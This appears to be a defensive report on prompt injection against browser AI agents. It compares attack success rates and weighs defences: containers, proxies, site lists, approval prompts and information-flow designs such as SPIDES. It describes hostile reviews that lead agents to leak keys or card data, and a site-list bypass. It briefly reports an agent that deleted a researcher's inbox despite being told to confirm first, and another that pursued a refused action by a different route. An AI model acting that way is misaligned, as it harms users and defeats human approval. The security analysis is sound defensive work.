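In results from February 2026, the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 varied widely with the environment and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, which is closer to using a browser, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

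Newer models resist prompt injection better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. For the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists coding, computer use and browser use among the areas where resistance improved most over Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that no attacks on Opus 5 browser agents succeeded in 129 scenarios, and that the success rate after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

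If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that agents meet, a result of zero would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. They are not a random sample, and a new kind of attack could succeed where all of them failed. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software, so it may not hold for Opus 5 in headless Chrome.

The Opus 5 figures are recent but not the latest. Anthropic has since released newer models, and their system card, which reports the developer's tests of them, has a section on prompt injection. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

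According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect prompt injection, which leaves about 2.9% of cases where it was not. This figure covers indirect injection in general, not browsers in particular. The model scored 99.99% for direct injection, but the indirect score is the relevant one for a browser agent because it mostly reads pages that other people wrote.

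*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds, and includes attacks that aim to steal data. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's current models. This implies that the model resisted the attacks in the other benchmarks PromptArmor knows of.

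### Why these rates do not form a ranking

It is tempting to put the results in order and conclude that Opus 5 is far safer than Atlas. The tests differ too much for that:

| Result | Software under test | Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues, 2025 | Browser Use, driving a browser from outside | Handwritten text, sometimes reworded for a model | 80–100% for file theft and public posts |
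| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Atlas, built-in agent | Handwritten text, three runs per pair of sites | 66% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, leaks to Reddit | Text that a model improved with feedback | 54% |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Claude for Chrome, extension | Anthropic's own tests | 23.6%; 11.2% with new safeguards |
| PYMNTS, on November 2025 tests | Claude for Chrome, improved safeguards | Adaptive, combining known techniques | About 1% |
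| VentureBeat, on Opus 4.6 | Model using a graphical interface, no safeguards | One attempt; 200 attempts | 17.8%; 78.6% |
| The Decoder, on Opus 5 | Browser agents in Anthropic's software | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Cross, on GPT-6 Sol | Model, not specific to browsers | OpenAI's own evaluation | About 2.9% |

The number of attempts alone can change how resistant a model looks. Opus 4.6 would look moderately resistant from its one-attempt figure alone, but vulnerable from its 200-attempt figure alone. A real attacker's situation is often closer to 200 attempts, because posting another comment takes almost no effort.

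An attacker who can observe the agent's response and revise the text will usually beat one who writes it once, as the rise from 20% to 54% on Reddit shows. Even Anthropic's results for Claude for Chrome are not strictly comparable with each other, because the November 2025 test combined an adaptive attacker with improved safeguards. The fall from 11.2% to 1% probably reflects real progress, but it was not measured on one fixed test.

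The studies also counted different outcomes as successful attacks. SOPBench counts an attack only if the agent writes the exact private data on the second site. *Mind the Web* also counts attacks that only send the agent to another website, and these succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials. An agent could often be sent to another website without ever leaking anything, for instance because it has no private data.

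The rates are more useful for comparisons within a single experiment. SOPBench shows that forms are riskier destinations than comment threads, and the Opus 4.6 results show that safeguards help less against a persistent attacker than one might hope. To choose between two agents, an operator would have to run the same attacks on both, with the tools, logins and instructions the agents will have when deployed.

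### How a 1% chance accumulates

Even if each attack rarely succeeds, the risk of a leak grows as an agent encounters more of them. Suppose that each exposure to a malicious page has a 1% chance of causing a leak, independent of the other exposures. The chance of no leak in *n* exposures is then 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Exposures to malicious pages | Chance of at least one leak |
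|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

An exposure here means a page that contains an attack. If one page in 1,000 contained an attack, an agent that read 100 pages a day would encounter one about every ten days and take almost three years to encounter 100. A company with 200 such agents would reach that total in five days. The one-in-1,000 figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a rate that seems acceptable for one person may not be for a large fleet.

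Independence means that the outcome of one exposure does not change the odds of the next. The Opus 4.6 results show that this assumption can be badly wrong. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 98% of cases after 20 attempts and in nearly all after 200. The measured figure after 200 was 78.6%. The model probably resisted in some scenarios however often the attacker tried, and failed early in others. The formula therefore overstates the risk from repeated attempts of the same kind.

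In a fleet, agents that use the same model are likely to be vulnerable to the same text. Leaks may still average 1% of exposures, but they come in clusters, because most malicious pages get no data and one that works gets it from many agents at once. An attacker can also buy access to the same model and test a page privately before publishing it, which may raise the rate far above 1%.

Anthropic's own 1% figure comes from tests with a simulated attacker that tries many techniques, while an ordinary malicious page may contain only one. Using the figure unadjusted in the formula as the risk of reading one malicious page would overstate the risk from a careless attacker and could understate the risk from one who has found a new technique.

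### Demonstrations and harm to real users

None of these experiments stole a real user's data. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used their own accounts and test pages, Shapira and colleagues used dedicated accounts on outside services, and LayerX planted the login that its agents stole. PromptArmor's theft of credentials through Antigravity was also a demonstration. These tests can show that an attack is possible, and sometimes how often it succeeds under test conditions, but not how often criminals try it.

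Public records sometimes fail to separate demonstrations from actual thefts. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes the LayerX demonstration, in an entry titled *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), because it could lead to breaches of personal data. The entry's AI-generated summary also credits the technique to the University of Washington, whose paper describes a different attack. Counting the entries in such a database as thefts would overestimate the harm.

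The evidence from real machines consists of crossmem's account of a stolen session token and the forum post about an Antigravity agent that displayed local passwords. Neither establishes that a prompt injection succeeded, and it is unknown whether anyone unauthorised received the passwords.

Cross cites an IBM estimate that breaches from prompt injection cost $5.89 million on average. Operators can't use this estimate to work out how likely a browser agent is to leak data in a given year, because it measures the cost of breaches rather than their frequency and is not specific to browsers.

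Victims may also fail to notice a leak, especially if they rely on the agent's account of what it did. An organisation that keeps no record of what its browsers send could lose data without knowing there was a leak to report.

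## How well do isolation, site lists and approval steps prevent leaks?

Even the best models sometimes follow injected instructions, so operators also restrict the browser. They can keep private data out of it, limit the sites it can contact, or require a person to approve its actions. Isolation and site limits work well for an agent with a narrow task. Approval is popular, but in two experiments from 2026, people approved between 24% and 67% of the requests they should have refused, depending on how the software presented them.

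### Keeping private data out of the browser

The simplest form of isolation is a disposable profile, which gives an attacker no logged-in accounts to use. Google's DevTools server keeps the profile in a temporary directory until the browser closes, and Playwright's server keeps it in memory.

Without saved cookies, the agent can't do anything that requires an account. Operators often respond by loading them, which brings back the risk. It is safer to give the agent its own account with few rights, such as one that can view a company dashboard but not change it, though an attacker could still steal what the dashboard shows.

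Deleting the browser profile does not clear the model's context, which was the source of the leaks in the SOPBench experiments. An operator who creates a new profile therefore also needs to start a new conversation. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) recommends wiping the agent's memory whenever the operator suspects an attack.

A company that runs several agents also needs a separate Chrome process and debugging connection for each one, because browser contexts do not isolate the agents from each other. Running separate processes uses more memory.

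A container protects the machine's other files by giving programs their own file system. The programs also get their own network settings, but they share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes it harder to break out of but slower to start. Either can stop an agent from uploading a private file, as long as the operator has not made that file available inside it.

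Containers also limit the damage if a page exploits a browser flaw to run its own code. Playwright's *Networking and Security* tells users never to browse untrusted content with Playwright or its MCP server because it is "not a secure sandbox". That advice would rule out much of what people use browser agents for, and an operator who browses untrusted content anyway should at least add a container or virtual machine. Mudryi and colleagues list several ways a container can fail: an attacker may combine a browser flaw with a container flaw, operators may loosen the restrictions to get graphics acceleration working, and the container may hold stored credentials in ordinary files.

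Limits on an agent's file tools are weaker than a container because they work only if the tool checks each path correctly. Google's DevTools server restricts its file tools to permitted folders. From version 0.24.0 until 1.1.0, it checked the text of a path without following symbolic links, which point to other locations. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-53766* (2026), the upload tool could follow a link inside a permitted folder to a file outside it and send that file to the web page open in the browser. The entry's severity score of 6.1 is based on no loss of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with that description. If the server ran in a container, the link could reach only files in the container.

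Some tools keep passwords out of the model's context by giving it a placeholder, which the software replaces with the real password when the agent types it. Playwright's server offers this, but Playwright's *Configuration* calls it a convenience rather than a security boundary. Mudryi and colleagues showed why when they used text in a GitHub issue to get a Browser Use agent to submit its stored credentials to a site they controlled. The model did not need to know the password, because the software filled it in.

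Isolation reduces what an attacker can take, but an isolated browser can still open any address on the web. In PromptArmor's attack on Antigravity, a browser without the developer's everyday logins still sent out credentials from the project's files.

### Controlling destinations from outside the agent

Egress control limits where the browser can send data. Operators often combine a firewall with a proxy, a program that makes connections on the browser's behalf. To contact a site, Chrome sends the host's name to the proxy, which connects only if the host is on the operator's list. The firewall blocks all other outgoing traffic, so a program can't avoid the check by connecting directly.

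The proxy and the firewall are both necessary. Google's and Playwright's servers have an option that sends Chrome's traffic through a proxy, but it doesn't affect scripts the agent runs in a terminal. It may also miss WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls and which can bypass an ordinary web proxy. Because the proxy looks up host names itself, the firewall can also block the browser's own DNS lookups, which attackers can use to send data out.

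A proxy checks connections against its list of allowed sites whichever library or tool the agent uses. If the model runs JavaScript in a page, or an allowed site redirects the browser to another host, the proxy checks the new connection too. Neither the model nor the page can change the list, as long as the agent has no access to the proxy's settings.

The main drawback of site lists is that many agents need the open web. A research agent can't follow a search result to a site that nobody has approved, and even an approved page may load its scripts and images from a dozen other hosts. Each host the operator adds to repair a broken page is another place data could be sent. Vardanyan, whose company operates a browser agent, therefore argues for specialised agents. One that copies customer records into Salesforce, for example, could reach only Salesforce and the system that holds the records.

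Because traffic is encrypted, a proxy can usually allow or refuse a host but can't distinguish a search from a post containing a stolen key. The operator can let the proxy decrypt traffic by installing the proxy's certificate in the browser. But the proxy can then read every password and cookie the browser sends, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

### Site lists inside the agent's software

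Many operators use a site list in the agent's software instead because it requires only one setting. Google's DevTools server can block addresses that match a pattern, or allow only those that do. The blocking option applies to page navigation and to the images, scripts and other resources a page loads.

The option that allows only listed addresses requires Chrome 149 or later. Classmethod's *I tried to use the Chrome DevTools MCP URL allowlist* (August 2026) describes using it with a Cloudflare cloud browser that ran Chrome 145. The server connected but returned an error at the first browser action. This is safer than running without the list, but an operator who removed the option to get the agent working would lose that protection.

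Playwright's origin lists are weaker than a proxy. According to Playwright's documentation, the lists "do not affect redirects" and someone can deliberately work around them. If an allowed site redirects the browser to an attacker's server, the list may not block the redirect, but a proxy would check the second host.

A flaw in Browser Use's list of permitted sites let attackers bypass it completely. A web address can include a username and password, separated by a colon, before the host name. To remove any port number, the code discarded everything after the first colon and treated the rest as the host. An attacker could therefore put a permitted site's name in place of the username, and the code would approve the address even though the browser would connect to a different host.

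GitLab's advisory on the flaw, *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), confirms that it affected all versions of Browser Use before 0.1.45, which contains the fix. Mudryi and colleagues, who found the flaw, rate it critical at 9.3, while GitLab rates it medium at 4. GitLab's score is reasonable for the bug alone, because an attacker still has to get the agent to open the address. The researchers' score better reflects the risk to an operator who relied on the site list, which they describe as Browser Use's only security mechanism.

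A proxy would have received the real host name and could have refused it, unless the request was to a service on the browser's own machine. By default, Chrome connects to such services directly, even when it uses a proxy for everything else. The researchers' example reached one of these services. To prevent that, an operator has to keep private services off the machine or container where the browser runs.

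### Why an allowed site can still leak data

A list of allowed sites can permit a leak even when it is correctly enforced. If GitHub is on the list, an agent can post a stolen key in a public issue, and the attacker can read it there. The proxy can detect only a connection to GitHub, whether the agent is reading documentation or publishing the key. Google Forms, cloud storage and shared hosting have a similar problem, because the attacker can have an account on the same host as the user. A pattern that allows every subdomain of a hosting service also allows any subdomain the attacker registers there.

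Sites that show their users a log of incoming requests are riskier to allow, because an agent can leak data to them just by opening an address. Antigravity's default list included one such site, webhook.site. An operator reviewing a list should therefore consider who can read what the browser sends to each host, as well as whether the host is reputable.

Site lists do not prevent prompt injection. *When your user is an AI agent* points out that a site the operator trusts can still carry malicious instructions in comments, advertisements or compromised pages. An attacker has few opportunities if the list contains only read-only reference sites without public comments, but the agent can then do few tasks.

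A website can add its own restriction through Connection Allowlists, the experimental Chrome feature described earlier. Chrome for Developers scheduled the public trial for Chrome 148 to 151, and the trial version covered ordinary pages but not background workers. The feature is most useful when the agent's operator also runs the website.

### Chrome's safeguards for its own agent

Google built finer controls into Gemini in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that assigns sites to two sets for each task. The agent may read from sites in the read-only set, and may also click and type on sites in the read-writable set. A separate component decides which sites are relevant, without seeing untrusted page content. If the user asks for a summary of a recipe on a blog, this component should not add the user's bank site to either set.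 The agent then could not read the account balance, even if the blog contained instructions to do so.

The protection is weaker when a task needs both sites. If the user asks the agent to check their bank balance and then buy the ingredients from a shop, the agent could type the balance into a review on the shop's site, because the design allows data from any readable site to reach any writable one. The first version also tracked only the read-writable set, unlike the full design. That may explain why the University of Washington researchers found in early 2026 that Gemini could read embedded content from another origin. The full design would hide such content unless its origin was relevant to the task.

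Google's second safeguard, the User Alignment Critic, is a separate model that reviews each action the main model proposes and rejects those that don't serve the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, not the raw page, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly. After a rejection, the main model can make a new plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. The critic's limited information also makes some judgements harder. For example, the user may have wanted to post a comment, and the only danger may be in the comment's text.

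Chrome also runs a classifier that checks each page for prompt injection while the main model works, and blocks actions based on content it judges malicious. Vardanyan objects that such a classifier reads the same untrusted text as the agent, so an attacker can write text that looks harmless to it or manipulates it. That is a good reason not to rely on a classifier alone, and Google doesn't. Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't catch everything.

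Other checks follow fixed rules. Chrome restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones, much as OpenAI's link check does. The agent must get the user's approval before opening certain sensitive sites, including banks, or signing in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before making purchases or sending messages. Parker gives no figures for how much each layer reduces successful attacks.

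A program that controls Chrome through CDP inherits none of these safeguards, so its operator has to supply substitutes:

| Safeguard in Gemini in Chrome | Nearest substitute for an outside program |
|---|---|
| Sets of readable and writable sites | A proxy or site list, which usually treats reading and writing alike |
| Second model that checks actions | A separate model that reviews tool calls without seeing page text |
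| Injection classifier | A classifier that checks each snapshot before the main model reads it |
| Restriction to known public addresses | An index of public addresses, which the operator would have to build or obtain |
| User confirmation | An approval step in the agent's software |

Building an agent into the browser creates risks of its own. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a malicious extension with basic permissions could take over Chrome's Gemini panel and gain access to local files. Google fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-0628, in early January 2026.

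### What happens when people have to approve

An approval step can stop a leak that a site list permits, because a person may notice that a comment the agent is about to post contains a bank balance. The software has to enforce the step, since an agent may not follow an instruction to ask first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox. A website's own consent screen may also fail, because a browser agent can press the button itself without any person seeing the screen, as *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) notes.

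Many approval prompts give people little information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in existing products show only a raw command on one line. In a browser, the equivalent would be a prompt that asks the user to approve a click on "Post" but doesn't show the text the agent has typed.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much reviewers benefit from better information. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Injected text causes the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

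The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
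| The same facts, organised around the action's outcome | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Reorganising it may have helped too, but the adjusted difference between the last two versions was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took about twice as long as with the short description. Real reviewers could do worse, because attacks are rare in ordinary work and reviewers would have less reason to be suspicious than the study participants, who faced an attack in half the requests.

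Frequent requests also lead users to approve out of habit without looking, a problem Vardanyan calls "permission overload". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), based on interviews and observations with 12 people, found that lapses in oversight often happened without the user noticing.

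Some users turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the software approved actions automatically, in some cases because the user would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 105, and some reports involved both problems.

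Yan's experiment found no evidence that fewer prompts lead to more careful decisions. In it, 113 people who did not work in software went through a simulated day with an agent that proposed 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group had to approve or refuse every action, and blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. For a second group, a model automatically allowed eight routine actions and left the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, for the participants to decide. This group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions.

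A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, mainly because they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when asked. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered. The session involved no attacker, and it lasted only minutes, which is too short to show much about fatigue over a working day. The result still suggests that an operator who knows an agent should never read bank data should forbid it instead of adding an approval prompt.

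Refusing a request may not stop an agent from pursuing the same outcome either. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit. For a headless agent, the software should treat an unanswered request as refused and block other ways to reach that outcome.

### A coding agent that tests one local page

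A coding agent that only needs to test a web page on the developer's machine is one of the easiest cases to secure, because its browser doesn't need the internet. Suppose the page is part of a shop application. The developer runs the application in a container called "webtest", started with no network access, and installs Chrome and Google's DevTools server in the same container. The agent's software stays outside, where it can reach the model's host, and uses this configuration:

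```json
{"mcpServers": {"local-page": {
  "command": "docker",
  "args": ["exec", "-i", "webtest", "chrome-devtools-mcp",
    "--headless",
    "--isolated",
    "--allowedUrlPattern=http://localhost:3000/*",
    "--javascriptEvaluation=false",
    "--redactNetworkHeaders",
    "--usageStatistics=false",
    "--performanceCrux=false"]
}}}
```

The first line of arguments starts the server inside the container. The agent's software communicates with it through standard input and output, so the browser needs no outside network connection. The next options give Chrome a temporary profile and restrict it to the local page. The configuration also turns off the script tools, which makes some debugging harder, and removes sensitive headers from network data before the data reaches the model.

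The last two options turn off the default sharing of usage statistics and the default sending of addresses from performance tests to a Google service. The container can't send either without a network, but the options matter if someone later connects it. The allowlist requires Chrome 149 or later, and the server should be version 1.1.0 or later, which includes the fix for symbolic links. The container should hold only the project's files and test credentials.

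Attackers could still put instructions in front of the agent, for instance in customer reviews that the developer copied from the live shop as test data. What they could achieve depends mostly on the agent's other tools:

| Attack | Result with this configuration |
|---|---|
| A review tells the agent to open an outside address containing a key | Fails, because the list refuses the address and the container has no network |
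| A malicious script in the page tries to send data out | Fails, because the container has no network |
| A review gets the agent to send a file with a terminal command | Succeeds if the terminal runs outside the container with internet access |
| The agent puts data in the address of an image in its reply | Succeeds if the chat program loads remote images |
| The agent adds code to the application that will send data later | Succeeds after release if nobody catches it in review |
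| A page exploits flaws in both Chrome and the container | Succeeds, but is much harder to carry out |

The developer can close the terminal route by running the agent's commands in the container too. Page text still goes to the model's host, so the test data should not include real customers' details.

The configuration becomes harder to maintain when the shop needs an outside service, such as a payment company's test system. If the developer gives the container access to that service, the browser can still open only the local page, but the shop's server can now send data out. If an agent typed a key into a payment form, the browser would send it only to localhost, which the list permits, and the server would forward it to the payment company. The key would then be in the company's records, though an attacker would need access to the payment account to read it.

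## Can tracking where data came from stop the remaining leaks?

In the earlier example of an agent that checks a bank balance and then buys ingredients, the shop needs the delivery address but should not receive the balance. Both would go to the same host, perhaps through the same form, so a rule based only on the destination has to allow both or block both.

Data can also leak past such a rule through several steps that could each be part of ordinary work. In an example from *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an agent reads a credential, packs it into an archive and uploads the archive to a permitted host.

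Information-flow control is meant to separate wanted transfers from leaks by recording where data came from and who may have it. In Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, the agent's software labels incoming data, copies the labels to anything the agent produces from that data, and checks them before each action.

Microsoft gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One, from Priya, contains early sales figures. Another, from Marco, asks about sales, but Marco isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply could contain anything from either, so only people who could read both may receive it:

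{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The software therefore doesn't send the reply to Marco automatically. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the software could send the reply.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for agents that use tools. It suits an email tool, because each message has a sender and recipients, and sending one has a known effect. A browser provides much less information about where data came from or what an action will do. A shop's page can contain the shop's own text, a stranger's review and the customer's card details, all from one origin, and a click can open a link or delete an account.

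### Four designs for browser agents

Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with this. They differ mainly in what they track:

| Design | What it tracks or checks | Response to a problem | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | The origins of text the agent writes into a page | Asks the user | Leaks within one site, and harmful actions that move no data |
| UCM | Which parts of a page the site's owner can't vouch for | Hides them from the main model | Leaks of private data, and false answers about hidden text |
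| ceLLMate | Web requests, against a policy for the task | Blocks the request | Misuse of requests that the policy permits |
| SPIDES | The trustworthiness and permitted readers of each page element | Hides the element, and asks the user about risky actions | Mistakes by a model that has read only trusted text |

Wang and colleagues, who created SOPBench, also built SOPGuard and added it to the BrowserOS browser. SOPGuard stores whatever the agent reads, along with the page's origin. When the agent produces something new, such as an average of figures from two sites, SOPGuard prompts the model to identify which stored items it used and labels the result with all of their origins. Before the agent writes text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's origins with the page's. If any differ, it shows a pop-up for the user to approve or deny the transfer.

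Wang and colleagues chose to ask the user because many transfers between sites are legitimate, such as sending order details from a shop to a friend on Discord. The same-origin policy has never stopped people from copying data themselves, and the researchers argue that a transfer the user approves is equivalent. They also tested five detectors of malicious pages as an alternative, but none had both few misses and few false alarms. BrowseSafe, for example, missed 41% to 64% of malicious pages, depending on the type of site. A detector also can't prevent a leak if the page contains no attack.

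With SOPGuard, BrowserOS had no violations on SOPBench, either under attack or when summarising a page with an embedded frame. Its success on ordinary tasks did not change measurably, and it took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. But the researchers don't count an approved transfer as a violation, so this result excludes leaks that a user approves by mistake. In the approval experiments described earlier, people approved at least 24% of the requests they should have refused.

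SOPGuard also relies on a language model to work out the origins. Wang and colleagues scored each answer by dividing the number of origins found in both the correct and inferred sets by the number found in at least one of them. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 out of 1 with up to ten origins, while GPT-5.4-mini did worse. An attacker can target this step with text that makes the model name the current page as the only source. In tests, such attacks raised the violation rate only slightly and needed many more attempts, but the researchers acknowledge that stronger ones may be possible.

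UCM avoids this weakness by keeping hostile text away from the main model. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes how it replaces reviews, comments and similar content with placeholders. If the agent needs information from a review, it queries an isolated model that can read the review but can't use the browser. The isolated model may return only a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list, so it can't pass on an instruction such as "open this address".

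The researchers tested UCM on GitLab, a code-hosting website. They strengthened an existing set of attacks because the originals no longer worked on recent models. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4, 8% with a warning in its instructions, and never with UCM. In separate tests on custom websites, UCM multiplied the median cost of a task by 1.05 to 1.84.

An attacker can still trick the isolated model into giving a false answer. Suppose a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are hidden from the agent, so it asks the isolated model whether each one matches. If an attacker has named a project in a way that tricks the model into answering yes, the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project. UCM also doesn't track who may receive private data.

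*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks web requests instead. The website supplies a map that links each type of request to an action, such as "place order". A model then uses the user's task to select which actions to permit, without seeing any web pages, and the user confirms them. A policy can cap an order at $50 and also count orders, so the agent can't get around the cap by placing two $49 orders.

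Requests are easier to control than clicks. In an early experiment, an agent that was blocked from opening the site Hacker News directly got there through a search engine. ceLLMate was tested on GitLab with 12 scripts written to carry out an attacker's goals, on the assumption that the attacker had already taken over the agent. It blocked all 12, and browsing took 7.25% to 15% longer. In a separate test, three models chose the correct policies for more than 94% of tasks.

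If the task requires commenting on a GitLab issue, ceLLMate also lets the agent post a stolen key there. A list of allowed sites has the same weakness, but it applies to whole sites rather than individual actions.

### How SPIDES labels a shop page

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tracks both whether the agent can trust a piece of content and who may receive it. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators give their pages integrity and reader labels. The integrity label is "trusted" if the operator vouches for the content and "untrusted" otherwise. The reader label lists who may receive the content, which can include the user and particular origins.

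The paper's example is a shop page with earbuds for sale, a hostile review and the customer's saved card:

| Element | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| "Aurora Buds, £79.00" | Trusted | Everyone |
| A review telling the agent to ignore its instructions and email x@evil.io | Untrusted | Everyone |
| Saved card ending in 4471 | Trusted | The user and shop.com |

SPIDES also keeps a label for the main model's context, which is everything that model has read so far. The context starts as trusted and readable by everyone. If the model reads untrusted text, the context becomes untrusted. If it reads private data, the context becomes readable only by those permitted to read both the new data and everything before it. The label can become stricter during a session but never looser.

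SPIDES hides an element if showing it would make the context label stricter. With *I* for integrity and *R* for readers, it hides the element when

(*I*_context = trusted and *I*_element = untrusted) or *R*_context ⊄ *R*_element.

The second part means that someone who may read the context may not read the element. At the start, the review meets the first condition and the card meets the second, so the main model gets something like this:

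```text
heading: Aurora Buds, £79.00
latest review: [var_2]
payment: [var_3]
```

The names in brackets are variables that stand for the hidden text. The agent can send a variable and a question to an isolated model, and the answer comes back as another variable. This lets the agent give the user a summary of the review without the main model reading it. The agent can also reveal a variable to the main model, which tightens the context label.

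Before each action, SPIDES applies up to two tests. The trusted-action test passes if neither the context nor the details of the action contain anything untrusted. The permitted-flow test passes if the receiving site is among the readers of both the context and any variables in the action. The required test depends on the action:

| Action | Test it must pass |
|---|---|
| Reading a page or listing tabs | None |
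| Clicking, opening an address or submitting a form on a listed site | Trusted action |
| The same actions on any other site | Either test |
| Filling in a form without submitting it, on any site | Either test |
| Running code | None, because SPIDES always blocks it |

The rule is strictest for clicks on listed sites because SPIDES assumes the user has accounts only on those sites, where a click could spend money or delete something. If an action breaks the rule, SPIDES stops it and prompts the user.

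### A purchase and an email

Suppose the user asks the agent to buy the earbuds with the saved card. The agent reveals the card to check that it is the right one, then clicks "Buy". Later it reveals the review, and the model follows the instruction to send an email. The user's email site is on the trusted list. The labels change as follows:

| Step | Context label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the page | Trusted; everyone | The review and card stay hidden |
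| The agent reveals the card | Trusted; the user and shop.com | The main model can read the card details |
| The agent clicks "Buy" on shop.com | Trusted; the user and shop.com | Allowed, because the context is trusted |
| The agent reveals the review | Untrusted; the user and shop.com | The main model can read the hostile text |
| The agent tries to open the user's email site | Untrusted; the user and shop.com | Stopped, because the context is untrusted |

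The agent might try to put the card details in an address on evil.io instead. Evil.io isn't on the trusted list, so the request would need to pass only one of the two tests to go through. It fails the trusted-action test because of the review, and the permitted-flow test because evil.io isn't among the readers. Rewording or encoding the card details makes no difference, because everything the main model writes carries the context label.

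The rules offer less protection before the agent reads the review. The context is still trusted then, so SPIDES would let the agent type the card details into a form on any site, including evil.io. Zverev and colleagues allow this because no attacker could have influenced the decision, but the model could still make a mistake. In the AgentTell experiments described earlier, agents revealed private facts through ordinary choices, and SPIDES could miss similar leaks if an agent had read only trusted text. The test setup also treats the user's own request as readable by everyone, so the rules don't limit who can receive private details in it. Requiring the permitted-flow test for every transfer would catch more mistakes, but users would have to approve more actions.

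### The test on 28 linked sites

Zverev and colleagues built and labelled 28 linked websites, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. They created 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving information between origins, and 56 attacks. Half the attacks were meant to leak private data, and half to make the agent do something unauthorised. They ran everything five times on each of five models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra) and three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5).

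The ranges below show the lowest and highest average among the models:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

These rates measure how well each defence limits the damage after the model has failed. In 50 of the attacks, if a hostile instruction reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's choice with a fixed series of actions that served the attacker. Real models often refuse such instructions, so an operator should not expect the same rates in use.

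The other six attacks used false data instead of instructions, and for these the researchers kept the models' real responses. UCM stopped all 50 instruction attacks, but the six false-data attacks succeeded against it 43.3% to 63.3% of the time. A version of UCM that hides the isolated model's answers from the main model also stopped every attack, but it completed fewer tasks than SPIDES with every model.

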